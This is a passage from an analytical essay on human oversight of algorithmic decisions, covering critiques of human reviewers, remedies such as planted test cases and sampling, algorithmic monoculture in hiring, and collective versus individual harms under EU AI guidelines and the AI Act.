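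### The case against relying on overseers

In a 2022 critique, the American scholar Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. He argues that the policies depend on "an uninterrogated assumption" that people can oversee algorithms effectively, although the evidence suggests that they cannot. As a result, he argues, the policies make flawed algorithms look acceptable and let officials blame the overseer when something goes wrong. Wilson and colleagues quote his description of oversight as a "loophole" through which agencies can adopt such algorithms and avoid accountability.

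The first step has considerable support, at least for people who review single recommendations under ordinary working conditions. The second is harder to prove because it depends on what agencies would have done without an oversight policy. An agency that could not point to a human reviewer might abandon its tool, as Green would hope, or it might run the tool without a reviewer.

Madeleine Elish's idea of the "moral crumple zone" describes how the wrong person can be blamed for an accident. She developed it from the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. On the Air France flight, ice on the speed sensors caused the autopilot to switch off, and the pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude. They failed to recognise that the aircraft had stalled, and all 228 people on board died. According to Koulu's summary, Elish concluded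 that people blamed both accidents on human error, although the design of the systems and the way operators had to work with them also contributed.

Rules can help create a moral crumple zone, which protects the technology by shifting blame to the nearest human. According to Elish, aviation certification standards recognise only mechanical failure as a fault of the machine, so if no part broke, only the pilot can be held responsible.

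At the welfare agency, the caseworker's name appears on every approval, so if the tool misreads bonuses and she approves three wrongful benefit stops, her manager can trace them to her in minutes. It takes much longer to establish that the software company never tested the tool with the tax office's new data format. Blaming her would be fair only if she had the payslip, enough time and the authority to act.

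Wilson and colleagues criticise organisations' language as "humanwashing", which they define, by analogy with greenwashing, as the use of words that present a system in the best possible light without revealing its possible disadvantages. Their main example is the phrase "human in the loop". In early robotics, the loop was a real path that carried information from sensors to a controller and instructions back to the machine, and a person could take a place on it. A decision system usually has no such return path, because it takes in information from many sources and outputs a decision.

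Being "in the loop" can also mean two things. Someone whose colleagues keep her in the loop receives information but does not normally have to act, while a person in a control loop changes what happens. A company could truthfully say that staff are in the loop because they receive a weekly report, and customers would assume that those staff check decisions. Wilson and colleagues recommend asking what effect the person has on the decision and whether there is evidence of it. Their paper is an argument about language and does not measure how common humanwashing is, but they propose surveys and workplace observation to find out what the people "in the loop" do.

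### Koulu on neglected research and empty procedure

In the first of two articles from 2020, Koulu traces the idea of human control to American aviation research after the Second World War. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts published a list of eleven statements about what people and machines each do better. He judged machines better at speed, power and computation, and people better at perception, judgment and improvisation. Designers could use the list to assign each task to whichever was better at it.

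In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator. The operator's job is then usually to monitor a machine for long periods and take over when it fails, and people do both badly. Automating the easier parts of a job can also make the difficult parts harder.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows that a clear-cut division of work between people and automation can be dangerous. The EDPS says Boeing expected an automatic system to adjust the aircraft's stabiliser while pilots dealt with unusual situations. Two aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, after the system unexpectedly pushed the nose down and pilots with too little information and training struggled to override it.

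Koulu argues that EU policy documents still rely on an old opposition between humans and machines and ignore later research. She suggests that policymakers may have held false beliefs about what overseers can do, or may have wanted oversight for another purpose, such as making automated decisions seem legitimate. Her criticism is now partly out of date, because the AI Act mentions automation bias and the draft European standard includes testing for it.

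*Proceduralizing control and discretion* (Koulu, 2020) explains why lawmakers find oversight attractive despite its weaknesses. Human officials already make legal decisions, so adding a human overseer requires little change to existing institutions. Oversight is also easy to document, because a computer log can prove that somebody pressed a button or ticked a box.

Human oversight risks becoming a value in itself, an "empty procedural shell" used to justify automation without protecting anyone's rights. Koulu discusses a European Commission policy paper from February 2020 suggesting that only a human should be able to reject an application for social security benefits. The paper did not specify how the person and the system must interact for that review to protect the applicant. For example, a welfare agency's log might show that caseworkers approved all 400 recommendations to stop a benefit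 in one month, but not whether they opened any of the files. A better log could record how long each file was open and which documents the caseworker viewed, though even that would not prove that she thought about them.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

Supporters of oversight can reply that these failures call for better working methods, not for abandoning human review. Researchers have tested some methods on people:

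| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| People decide before they see the AI's recommendation | Less over-reliance, according to research cited in *Trusting the Tool* |
| The system explains its recommendation | Mixed: less over-reliance when checking the answer is easier than doing the task alone, but more in some other studies |
| Training exposes people to the system's failures | Less automation bias, according to research cited by the EDPS |
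| People take a test of unconscious bias first | Bias fell by 13% in the University of Washington experiment, according to HCAMag |

The first three methods mainly address excessive trust. They may not help people who already ignore good advice, as many professionals did in the Joint Research Centre's experiment. Someone who has recorded her own decision first might defend it more stubbornly when the system's advice differs. An agency therefore needs to know whether its staff tend to trust the system too much or too little before it chooses a remedy.

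Organizations can also test overseers with planted cases. Airport security staff use software that adds fictional weapons and other threats to X-ray images at unpredictable times, and they learn at once whether they spotted each one. The EDPS recommends similar tests for people who oversee automated decisions, because attention declines when real errors are rare.

If the welfare agency gave each caseworker one planted error every other working day, it would have about 110 results per person after a year. It could then see who needs training and whether performance declines towards the end of a shift. It would have to remove the planted claims before making any payments. The method works only for faults that someone has already thought of. Nobody at the agency would have thought of planting a misread bonus before the tax office changed its data format. The EDPS describes the method's use in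 security screening but gives no measured result for welfare or other administrative decisions.

### Sampling and second reviewers

An agency can also stop checking every claim and review a sample more carefully. This suits large numbers of decisions, but reviewers see most mistakes only after they have taken effect, and people outside the sample get no protection. Sampling is also better at finding common faults than rare ones. If the bonus problem affects 300 of the agency's 10,000 monthly claims, a random sample of 200 will almost certainly include at least one. If a fault affects only ten claims, the chance is about 18%.

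The EDPS recommends larger samples where the risk is high or the system is uncertain, and samples that represent different groups of people. Otherwise, a rare fault that affects only, for example, widows with foreign pensions could continue for years. The EDPS also wants developers and trainers to receive the findings, because correcting only the sampled claims would not fix the cause of the errors.

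In team oversight, a second reviewer checks the first one's decision, or both decide without knowing what the other thinks. Checking encourages accountability and suits decisions that can wait, while deciding separately better protects each reviewer from the other's influence. If the agency required a second ten-minute review only for the 400 recommended stops, it would need about 67 extra hours a month. This is manageable, but a second review helps little if both caseworkers trust the same misleading screen. The EDPS expects a second reviewer to catch occasional mistakes and reduce individual bias, but does not quantify the effect.

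Organisations increasingly use AI to check AI, which avoids boredom and fatigue but introduces other errors. *Beyond accuracy*, a September 2026 experiment on AI overseers, analysed 4,551 judgments on whether work complied with rules. Detailed accounts of how the work had been done led some AI overseers to confidently reject correct work, but did not make them miss errors. An agency using such a reviewer would have to measure its false alarms, as it would a caseworker's, and a human would still have to decide what to do with the rejected claims.

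### Designing institutions around weak overseers

Johann Laux, a legal scholar, starts from the expectation that overseers will sometimes be wrong, biased or self-interested. Democracies deal with the same problem by limiting and checking the power of officials, and he proposes to build a similar "institutionalised distrust" into human oversight. The EDPS sets out his six principles:

- **Justification:** an organisation explains in a report why it needs the system and what it expects from it.
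- **Periodic mandates:** overseers serve for limited terms or rotate, so that they do not grow too close to the organisation or the provider.
- **Collective decisions:** several people or bodies take part in supervision.
- **Limited competence:** each overseeing body has a narrow task, so that none gains too much power.
- **Accountability in law:** people can challenge the system and its overseers in court.
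- **Transparency:** the organisation discloses how oversight works, whether it is real or only symbolic, and how overseers performed in tests.

At the welfare agency, caseworkers might review the tool for six months and then return to other duties. The agency would publish how many planted errors they found, and a claimant could use a poor result in court. However, rotation would remove caseworkers just as they had learned the tool's weaknesses.

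Nobody appears to have tested the six principles together. Laux describes them as a general framework for local arrangements and does not promise that they would make AI risk-free. The EDPS says they may fail where an organisation's unwritten norms are biased. The interviews in the Joint Research Centre's study support that concern, since several reviewers who all put their employer first could easily agree on the same unfair result.

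Green proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to show that using one is appropriate and that evidence supports the kind of human oversight it plans. The public or its representatives should then be able to review that justification. For the benefits tool, the agency could give caseworkers several thousand old claims with known answers and compare their results with those of the tool alone. If the caseworkers made the results worse, the agency could not cite them as a safeguard.

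The proposal's main strength is that it replaces a vague assurance with one that can be tested. But caseworkers in a trial know they are being watched and have not yet spent a year approving recommendations that are nearly always right, so the agency would need to repeat the test during normal use. Nobody has tested whether such a rule would keep bad systems out of government, and an agency that wanted a particular tool would have a reason to design an easy trial.

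### Accountability and the chance to be heard

Another reply is that correcting errors is only one of several reasons to involve a human. In *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act*, Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that people often oversee AI poorly, but note that oversight can also promote dignity, legitimacy and accountability. Poor results in accuracy experiments do not refute these arguments.

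Financial regulators have moved towards the argument from accountability. In February, *BoE told 'human-in-the-loop' model is breaking down as AI scales* (Jakubowski, 2026) reported that industry participants had told the Bank of England that established controls were under strain. Firms were using generative AI and AI agents in their core processes, where there can be more results than staff can check. In May, executives from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, questioned relying on a human in the loop to govern AI. They thought retaining overall accountability mattered more, according to *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026).

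The FSB followed this in June with a consultation on twelve proposed "sound practices" for senior managers, according to Investment Week's *FSB outlines guidelines for AI adoption by financial institutions* (2026). This shifts attention from the clerk who checks each result to the people who choose the system and decide how to control it. Senior managers can pay for tests, hire more staff or withdraw the system. Holding them accountable does not itself catch errors. It gives them a reason to find a method that does, but only if regulators or courts are likely to act when they fail.

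The argument from dignity concerns the person affected by a decision. In her second article, Koulu identifies two human elements in legal decisions: an official's discretion to apply a rule sensibly in an unusual case, and an encounter in which people feel heard. She also cites the legal scholar Antoinette Rouvroy, who argues that apparent inefficiencies in court procedure may be useful because pauses give a judge time to think. An agency that removes every delay from its benefits process may also remove the time in which a caseworker would have called the applicant.

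Experiments on accuracy do not test whether oversight serves dignity. To find out, an agency would have to ask claimants whether they could explain their situation, and check whether their explanations ever changed a decision. A caseworker who approves files in 30 seconds without meeting anyone would fail this test as well as the one for accuracy. Her presence could even do harm. Teodorescu and colleagues observe that people are more likely to trust an AI system when they know a human is involved, so claimants who believe someone has read their files have less reason to appeal.

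## The argument that guidelines protect individuals and neglect collective goods

One criticism of AI ethics guidelines is that they protect the person a decision affects and neglect what a society holds in common, such as equality, fair elections and the rule of law. Research on human overseers mostly measures whether they catch errors in single decisions, but this criticism would hold even if they caught every error. Human rights organisations make almost the opposite complaint, that the guidelines take individual rights too lightly.

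### Individual, collective and societal harm

Smuha (2021), in *Beyond the individual*, divides the harm that AI can do into three kinds. Smuha had coordinated the EU expert group, but the article is mainly about EU law. It defines harm as a wrongful setback to an interest, and sorts harms by whose interest suffers:

- Individual harm sets back the interests of an identifiable person.
- Collective harm is the sum of the harms to the members of a group, who may be strangers to one another.
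- Societal harm sets back an interest of society at large, and goes beyond the sum of individual interests.

The terms are easy to confuse, because damage to a collective good is societal harm in this scheme and not collective harm.

Smuha gives three examples, each of which pairs a harm to society with a harm to an individual:

| Use of AI | Harm to an individual | Right the individual can invoke | Societal harm |
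|---|---|---|---|
| Biased face recognition | Discrimination against a person of colour | Non-discrimination | A less equal society |
| Voter manipulation | Use of a person's data to sway their vote | Data protection | Interference in elections, polarisation |
| Automated public decisions | A wrong or unfair decision | Good administration or a fair trial | Erosion of the rule of law |

Face recognition can cause all three kinds of harm at once. When it misidentifies someone because of their skin colour, it harms that person, and the harms to everyone misidentified this way add up to a collective harm. Even people who have never been scanned have an interest in living in a society that treats its members equally, and the system damages that interest too.

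The third example is the closest to human oversight. When software applies a legal rule, the result depends on design choices that few people ever see, and the official accountable for the decision may not know enough to judge it. Such systems often only advise, but this does little to reassure Smuha, because in an office with a large backlog a thorough review looks like mere delay. At the welfare agency, a claimant who wrongly loses a benefit suffers individual harm. But if no official can explain how the benefits tool applies the law, nobody can properly answer for it to the public, and this lack of accountability also concerns people who will never claim a benefit.

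Applied to guidelines, the criticism depends on four claims:

1. Guidelines base human oversight on the autonomy and rights of individuals.
2. A person who oversees single decisions cannot see harm that appears only across many decisions.
3. Some of the goods that AI can damage do not reduce to the interests of individuals.
4. Remedies that individuals have to start therefore leave those goods exposed.

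### How individualistic the guidelines are

The claim about autonomy has clear support. The EU expert group based the principle of respect for human autonomy on dignity and liberty, and derived oversight from that principle. Its passage on human agency is about what one person can know, challenge and refuse.

But the same guidelines reject an "unduly individualistic account of the human", on the grounds that individual freedom depends on collective social and constitutional foundations. One of their seven requirements covers society and democracy, and the people in command of a system are supposed to consider its wider economic and social effects. UNESCO's Recommendation adds public oversight. These texts therefore do not overlook collective goods.

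However, guidelines can mention a collective good without giving anyone the job of protecting it. An organisation that follows the EU guidelines can name the caseworker who reviews a claim, train her and give her a way to stop the tool. For effects on democracy, it has some questions in a self-assessment, and it may skip those it considers irrelevant. The team that assessed the SMIRK emergency brake skipped every question on social and environmental well-being as irrelevant.

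The oversight duty in the EU's AI Act is similarly narrower than the Act's stated purpose. That purpose, on the European Commission's *Article 1* page, is to ensure a high level of protection for health, safety and the fundamental rights in the EU Charter, "including democracy, the rule of law and environmental protection". Paragraph 2 on the Commission's *Article 14* page requires human oversight to aim at preventing or minimising risks to "health, safety or fundamental rights", and does not mention democracy or the rule of law.

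A lawyer could argue that Articles 1 and 14 cover the same rights. Article 1 introduces democracy with the word "including" after "fundamental rights", so the rights in Article 14 might include democracy as well. Germany's Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur) seems to read the Act this way. Its introduction to the Act, *Objectives, target group and application timeline*, refers to "fundamental rights such as democracy, the rule of law and environmental protection". But a person cannot hold democracy as a right in the way she holds a right to vote, and a court might decide that a purpose clause cannot add duties to an article that leaves them out.

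The difference would matter if, for example, the benefits tool treated every claimant correctly but was so opaque that ministers could not explain to Parliament how the agency applied the law. On the narrow reading, the overseer has no risk to prevent, because no claimant's right is in danger. On the wide reading, there is a risk, but the Act gives her few means of preventing it. Her powers under paragraph 4, such as overriding a result or stopping the system, suit a fault in one system but do not help with a lack of public explanation or an effect that many organisations produce together.

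Smuha found the same tendency in the Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act. Its ban on manipulative AI applied only where a system caused physical or psychological harm, so manipulation that damaged an election but harmed no particular person would have been legal. The proposal also provided for each high-risk system to be assessed in isolation, without regard to the possible effects of widespread or repeated use over time. The final Act partly met such objections. For example, its high-risk list includes systems intended to influence elections. But the people who oversee those systems still work under Article 14, which covers the same three interests.

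### What a reviewer of single cases cannot see

Oversight does not have to proceed case by case. A case-by-case reviewer misses aggregate harm almost by definition, but a supervisor who watches daily totals can notice that the benefits tool has started to stop too many payments, and a director can order a study of its effects by region. The reviewer's blind spot is therefore a serious objection only if some harms stay hidden at those levels too, which is possible.

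Five employers each receive applications from the same 10,000 people, and each rejects half of them. In one version, the employers judge independently, so a person's chance of being rejected by all five is one half to the fifth power, or 1 in 32. In the other, all five use the same screening tool with the same settings.

| | Independent judgments | One identical tool |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection rate at each employer | 50% | 50% |
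| Rejections in total | 25,000 | 25,000 |
| People whom all five reject | About 313 | 5,000 |
| People whom some accept and others reject | About 9,375 | None |
| People whom all five accept | About 313 | 5,000 |

A reviewer at any of the employers sees a normal rejection rate in both versions. She could read every file and confirm that each rejection followed her employer's criteria. Her supervisor's totals and the director's quarterly report would also look normal, because the difference appears only when somebody compares the lists of all five companies. Human oversight usually covers only one organisation, so even human command would not reveal the difference.

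The example resembles a case in *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), in which every company uses the same system, so each applicant gets interviews everywhere or nowhere. The paper calls this "outcome homogenization" and suggests that it also increases when different systems share components. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) mentions one kind of shared component, the large pre-trained models that developers adapt for many purposes. So five employers could buy from five different software companies and still depend partly on the same model.

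Each of the 5,000 loses every chance of an interview. If the rejections are wrongful, the sum of those losses is first of all a collective harm rather than a societal one. If the tool correctly identified people who could not do the job, they would have suffered a setback but not a harm in Smuha's sense.

A societal harm would have to affect an interest that successful applicants share with everyone else. *Algorithmic Pluralism* suggests a possible one through its idea of an opportunity structure, the set of paths by which people can reach things they value. A shared tool creates a bottleneck in that structure because failing at one point closes many paths. Everyone, including those who pass today, has some interest in a labour market without such bottlenecks. The same facts can therefore support a claim of societal harm, but only with the added premise that people share this interest.

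### What happened when employers shared a vendor

Many employers buy hiring tools from the same company, though they do not all use an identical tool. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records from pymetrics, whose software screened applicants for 156 employers. The data cover about 3.4 million people and 4.2 million applications from December 2018 to December 2022. Applicants play online games meant to measure traits such as willingness to take risks and planning ability. A model built for the position then either recommends them or does not. The researchers count applicants who are not recommended as rejected, because employers seldom consider them further.

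Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation. If each position had independently rejected the average share of applicants, 41.8%, the figure would have been roughly 3%. Of those who applied to ten positions, 4% received none, also more than chance would predict. This is partly because pymetrics reuses a person's game results for 330 days, so one poor set of results can count against them in many applications.

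The researchers compared this with an earlier experiment in which another team sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. In that experiment, the number of applicants whom every company ignored was about what independent decisions would produce. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that the excess may be a distinctive feature of screening by a single vendor. However, the comparison may exaggerate the vendor's part, because the invented applicants were about equally attractive. Real applicants differ in ability, and employers judging separately would also tend to reject the weakest ones.

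The effect was also much smaller than in the invented example. The researchers had pymetrics run 939 of the applicants through 495 of its models, and each person received a recommendation from at least 52. But people do not apply for every job. The researchers estimated that an applicant would need to make 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions were independent.

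The same records show that aggregate figures can hide discrimination. Across all positions, the software recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The ratio of those rates, 0.9, passes the American rule of thumb that prompts scrutiny when one group's rate falls below four-fifths of another's. But when the researchers examined each position separately, about 11% of positions failed the test for Black applicants, and those positions had received more than a quarter of all applications from Black applicants. An overseer who looks only at totals may therefore miss harms to particular people, just as one who reviews single files misses patterns.

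### Whether a shared tool leaves more people out

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, dispute that a shared tool excludes more people in the way that matters. Their main objection is that the number of jobs stays the same. If each of the five employers fills all 1,000 of its vacancies and nobody takes two jobs, 5,000 of the 10,000 applicants end up without work whether the employers share a tool or not. With independent screening, about 9,687 people get past at least one employer's first stage, but almost half of them still don't get a job.

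On this view, the tool changes who is left out but not how many people are. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that passing the first stage is worth much to someone who is not hired, though they concede that an interview can give her practice or encouragement. They also deny that a shared tool must be worse for disadvantaged groups. One biased tool can exclude a whole group, but so can an unlucky combination of many tools, and which is more likely depends on assumptions about how the tools behave. Bias may also be easier to find and correct in one tool than in the interaction of many.

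The objection is strong for jobs but weaker elsewhere. It assumes a fixed number of places, and Hedden and Raghavan accept that the result changes if everybody above a certain score succeeds. Loans and welfare benefits often work more like that. If five lenders independently refused half of 10,000 creditworthy people, nearly all of them could still borrow from someone. If the lenders shared one tool, 5,000 could not borrow from any of them, and their loans would not necessarily go to anyone else. Welfare claimants have even fewer alternatives, because they can usually apply to only one agency.

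Hedden and Raghavan take another objection to shared tools more seriously, which is that several imperfect tools together contain more information than one. They discuss a 2021 model in which two employers can each rank candidates with their own private method or a more accurate public one. Under certain conditions, each employer does better with the public method whatever the other does, yet the people they hire are less able on average than if both had kept their private methods. Neither employer makes a mistake, so a reviewer would find nothing to correct, but the labour market as a whole works less well. Averaging many tools into one could solve the problem, although Hedden and Raghavan are unsure whether this is practical.

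This is a better example than the 5,000 rejections of harm that can't be found in any individual decision. It also shows that such harm can occur without violating anyone's rights.

### Whether some goods are more than individual interests

The most philosophical part of the argument is the claim that some goods do not reduce to individual interests. Smuha supports it with the face recognition example, where the interest in an equal society differs from each person's interest in not suffering discrimination. She also draws on the legal scholar Karen Yeung, who argues that AI can destabilise the "social and moral foundations" of democratic societies. Human rights cannot work without those foundations, so a list of violated rights would not capture their loss.

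Salomé Viljoen, another legal scholar whom Smuha cites, points out that an organisation can use data about one person to draw conclusions about another who has never shared any. If thousands of past claimants let the welfare agency train its tool on their records, the agency can use patterns in those records to assess a new claimant. Their consent does not protect her, and the tool would still contain those patterns if she had refused to share her own data.

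Viljoen's point is a strong objection to any system of protection that relies on individual consent. But it does not show that some goods cannot be reduced to individual goods, because the new claimant is also an individual, and the harm to her is an ordinary individual harm with an unusual cause.

A reductionist, who thinks that whatever is good for a society must be good for its members, could reply that Smuha herself writes that individuals "share a higher interest" in living in an equal society, so damage to that interest harms them. Societal harm would then be greater than the total harm to the people the camera scanned, but not greater than the total harm to everyone, once that total includes the damage to each person's interest in equality.

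Defenders of irreducible goods can answer that adding up interests misrepresents goods such as a fair election. Suppose a campaign changes the winner by manipulating 2% of voters, and most citizens are better off under the new government. The election was still unfair, even if people's total gains exceed their losses. The reductionist can reply that every citizen also had an interest in a fair procedure, and add that to the sum. But it is unclear how much weight that interest should have for each person, and the weight chosen seems to come from a prior judgement that the election was unfair.

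The disagreement may never be resolved, but most of the criticism of guidelines does not depend on resolving it. The criticism rests on the claim that some harms are spread so thinly, or appear so late, that no single person has a good reason or a legal basis to act on her share. A reductionist can accept this claim. On the reductionist view, air pollution harms only individuals, yet governments do not rely on each resident suing each driver to control it.

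Smuha describes several features of societal harm that have this effect. Such harm often appears years after an organisation begins to use a system, and usually comes from widespread or repeated use rather than a single occasion. Responsibility is also divided among many people. Components from several suppliers interact within one system, several employees contribute to one organisation's practice, and several organisations may use similar systems. In the example of the five employers, each could truthfully say that the other four had done as much as it had.

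### Why individual remedies fall short

Smuha identifies three reasons why a person may not use a right that she has:

- The knowledge gap problem: she does not know that a system has harmed her, or cannot prove it. An applicant with five rejection letters has no way to tell that one tool produced them all.
- The threshold problem: she knows, but the harm to her is too small to justify the cost of a challenge.
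- The egocentrism problem: she has agreed to the practice, perhaps in return for a free service, and does not know or does not mind that it harms society.

The benefits tool illustrates the threshold problem. Suppose a rounding error costs each of 10,000 claimants 3 euros a month. Each loses 36 euros a year, and few people would spend a day appealing over that amount. The agency keeps 360,000 euros a year that it legally owes them. The lost money is a collective harm, and there is also a societal harm because a public authority breaks the law on a large scale and nobody makes it stop.

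Human oversight could close some of these gaps, since a caseworker can correct an error that the claimant does not know about. But she would have to notice 3 euros on a screen full of figures, and she has the same reason as the claimant to ignore it. The egocentrism problem is harder for an overseer to solve, because the file looks in order and the person has consented.

The main evidence against this part of the argument is that courts have used individual rights to protect collective goods. Smuha herself mentions two Dutch cases. In the Urgenda case, an environmental foundation sued the Dutch state over its climate policy. In December 2019 the Supreme Court upheld an order to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 25% from their 1990 level by the end of 2020. The court based its decision on two individual rights in the European Convention on Human Rights, the right to life and the right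 to private and family life.

The other case concerned SyRI, a system Dutch authorities used to combine data from many government files and find people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. Civil society organisations challenged the legislation behind it, and in February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the legislation violated the right to private life, partly because the system was too opaque for anyone to check. The ruling ended the use of SyRI for everyone, including people who had never heard of it.

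Both cases show that a right can protect far more people than those who invoke it, but they also depended on favourable conditions. Dutch law allows foundations and associations to sue in the general interest, so no resident had to prove a personal loss large enough to justify the effort. SyRI's opponents could learn that it existed because it had a basis in published legislation. Five private employers using the same tool would not have to disclose it in a statute. The court could strike SyRI down because it intruded on privacy. A system that used little personal data but made the state's decisions impossible to explain might have passed the same test.

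Smuha accepts that human rights remain essential and that most have a social side. She concludes that private enforcement is not enough and proposes additional remedies modelled on environmental law.

### Relational and ubuntu critiques

Other critics object to the view of the person they find in the guidelines. Feminist philosophers in particular have developed relational theories of autonomy, which reject the idea of an individual who first forms her own wishes and then needs protection from interference. On these theories, people learn how to choose from parents, teachers and friends, and can keep choosing only while others support them and take them seriously. A notice telling a claimant about the benefits tool therefore does little for her agency if she has nobody to help her understand it and no caseworker who will listen.

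Ubuntu, an ethical tradition from southern Africa, goes further. A common summary is that a person is a person through other people. On this view, people become fully human through their relations with others, so an action that damages those relations is wrong even if each individual has agreed to it. When the agency stops a benefit, the claimant may borrow from her sister, who then falls behind with her own rent, and neighbours may begin to suspect one another of fraud. An appeal that restores the payment does not repair these relationships. A supporter of ubuntu would want the agency and the people concerned to consider them together before the agency bought the tool.

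These critiques fit some guidelines better than others. UNESCO's Recommendation lists living in "interconnected" societies among its values, which is close to the language of ubuntu. The EU text is more open to the criticism, though it partly accepts the critics' point when it mentions the collective foundations of freedom.

A common worry about relational ethics is that communities can also oppress. Someone who wants to leave her family or refuse her neighbours' expectations needs an individual right to do so. Relational thinkers can answer that domination is a bad relationship, and that they also value autonomy, as an ability that good relationships build. Hildebrandt's argument about the incomputable self combines a relational view of identity with the individual's ability to contest a machine's results. In that form, the critique supports protecting individuals no less than before, though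 for a different reason, and protecting collective goods as well.

### Power-aware ethics

The German philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff focuses on power rather than relationships. His *Manifesto for a Power-Aware Ethics of AI* criticises the habit of centring ethics on the individual moral agent. Much of AI depends on data from the everyday behaviour of millions of users, each of whom acts reasonably or is simply having fun. The resulting harm to society is often visible only in aggregate. Mühlhoff compares people who miss it to someone who says there is no gender pay gap, only women who each receive a competitive wage.

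Mühlhoff therefore wants ethicists to ask who benefits from a system, who gains power through it, who is heard and which business model drives it. In his view, most ethical decisions about AI are political, because they concern whether a society wants to let certain actors use a technology in a way that affects everyone. He harshly criticizes academics who detect bias or draft guidelines for companies, because he thinks they fix the industry's problems for free and distract from that larger decision.

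This argument raises a difficulty for human oversight, because a caseworker who corrects the benefits tool makes it more accurate, which makes it easier for the agency to keep using it. She does not decide whether software should judge poor people's claims at all. The guidelines give that decision to the people in command, who work for the organisation that wants the tool, whereas Mühlhoff would give it to the public through democratic politics.

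The manifesto is less helpful on how to tell a harmful structure from a harmless pattern. Mühlhoff writes that whether structures exist is not primarily a question of fact but depends on a critical attitude, which makes it hard to see what evidence could prove a critic wrong. His own example needs no such attitude, since anyone with wage data can measure a pay gap. The study of pymetrics likewise found a structural effect with ordinary statistics, and its researchers needed the company's records most. It is also unfair to dismiss all repairs, because a claimant who gets her rent money back has gained something, whatever happens to the larger debate.

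### The opposite criticism

Human rights organisations argue that guidelines give individuals too little protection rather than too much, because nobody can enforce an ethical principle in court. Access Now's *Laying down the law on AI* made this case in response to the EU guidelines of 2019. Access Now, a digital rights organisation with a staff member in the expert group, welcomed the fact that the four ethical principles were based on fundamental rights. But it considered the guidelines only a first step, and complained that they discussed ethics at length while leaving out the legal part of "lawful, ethical and robust". It wanted binding safeguards and a list of uses that the EU would ban.

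Chatham House, a British research institute, similarly argues that discussions of AI governance have overlooked human rights. Many sets of principles do not mention them, and of those that do, only about 15% use them as a framework. Unlike ethics, which has many versions and no courts, human rights law has agreed texts, decades of case law and bodies that can order a remedy.

Chatham House also answers the charge of individualism by noting that human rights law already weighs individual rights against collective interests. States may restrict the right of peaceful assembly, for example, if the restriction is lawful and necessary in a democratic society for purposes such as public safety or protecting the rights of others. A court first decides whether the state has interfered with the right, then whether the interference was proportionate to its purpose.

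That answer covers only half of the problem, because a collective interest usually appears in the balancing test as a reason for limiting somebody's right. Critics of individualism worry about systems that damage a collective good when no individual right is at stake, which leaves nothing to balance and perhaps no one to bring a case.

An article from the United Nations University argues that the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and most ethical principles agree at a general level, but that the Declaration cannot settle the hard choices that arise when important values conflict. For example, AI for medical diagnosis can advance some human rights and endanger others. The article concludes that such cases need ethical reasoning. Chatham House would reply that courts have developed methods for handling these conflicts. Both can be right, since judges also reason about values when they decide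 what is proportionate.

Fukuda-Parr and Gibbons (2021), in *Emerging Consensus on ‘Ethical AI’*, show that the two criticisms are less opposed than they seem. They reviewed 15 guidelines, chosen because they looked strongest on human rights, and found that only about half were based on international human rights law. The rest tended to mention human rights without enforceable standards and to concentrate on a single right, privacy. They also fault guidelines for containing little on public participation, and for covering discrimination but neglecting the wider inequality that AI may cause within and between countries. Fukuda-Parr and Gibbons thus want stronger rights partly to protect the public interest.

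The review's sample of 15 guidelines was small and deliberately favourable, so guidelines in general are probably weaker on rights than these. The review also predates the UN Human Rights Council's 2026 resolution on AI and the final version of the EU's AI Act, which both responded to some of the same complaints.

### When a collective good becomes an excuse

Appeals to collective goods also carry a danger, because governments have often justified harm to individuals in the name of security, order or public finances. Access Now insists that potential benefit to society "cannot simply justify individual harm". Chatham House has a related concern about proposals to replace or extend the individual right to privacy with a group right. It thinks group privacy may be a useful political idea, but warns that group rights could displace the rights of individuals.

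SyRI shows why individual rights matter when a state appeals to a collective good. The Dutch state defended the system as a way to protect social security from fraud, and a welfare system that people trust is a collective good. The court accepted this aim but ruled that the legislation did not strike a fair balance between it and respect for private life. If collective goods had outranked individual rights, SyRI might have continued.

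The welfare agency could make the same argument for its benefits tool. Suppose the tool prevents 1 million euros of fraud a year but wrongly stops 50 families' payments. The agency might say that the public interest outweighs the families' loss. The families could reply that a public that values the rule of law also has an interest in the agency paying people what they are entitled to. Both sides can therefore appeal to collective goods, and the organisation that runs the system has an incentive to mention only those that support its case.

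One safeguard would be a rule that collective goods can justify adding protections but never removing them. An agency would have to examine the tool's effects on equality or public accountability, but could not cite those goods to deny a claimant her appeal. The rule is too strict to apply everywhere, since even basic freedoms such as assembly are limited for the public's benefit. It is more plausible for the procedural rights that matter most here, such as the rights to an explanation, a hearing and a correction, because they burden the public relatively little and help to show whether the claimed benefit is real.

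### What survives of the argument

The EU and UNESCO texts also address collective goods, which contradicts the broadest version of the criticism, that guidelines protect only individuals. The Urgenda and SyRI cases show that individual rights can serve collective ends. Whether some goods are irreducibly collective remains an open question, but a government does not have to settle it before dealing with harms that are too dispersed for anyone to challenge alone.

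The remaining objection is that the guidelines and the AI Act describe collective goods in their aims but assign oversight to people inside single organisations, whose information and powers mostly let them correct single systems. Better training or more time would not change that. All five employers in the example could have alert reviewers, honest directors and a working stop button, and still reject the same 5,000 people without knowing it.

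The company that supplied the tool could discover the overlap from its own records, as the pymetrics data show. However, Article 14 requires it to equip each employer's overseers to monitor that employer's use of the system. The company also sells the tool to all five employers and would lose customers if it found that they should not all use it.

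## Oversight by the public and its institutions

The EU guidelines' passage on human oversight contains one sentence about people outside the organisation that uses an AI system. It requires that public enforcers be able to exercise oversight in line with their mandate. Public enforcers are authorities that check whether organisations obey the law, such as data protection authorities or labour inspectorates.

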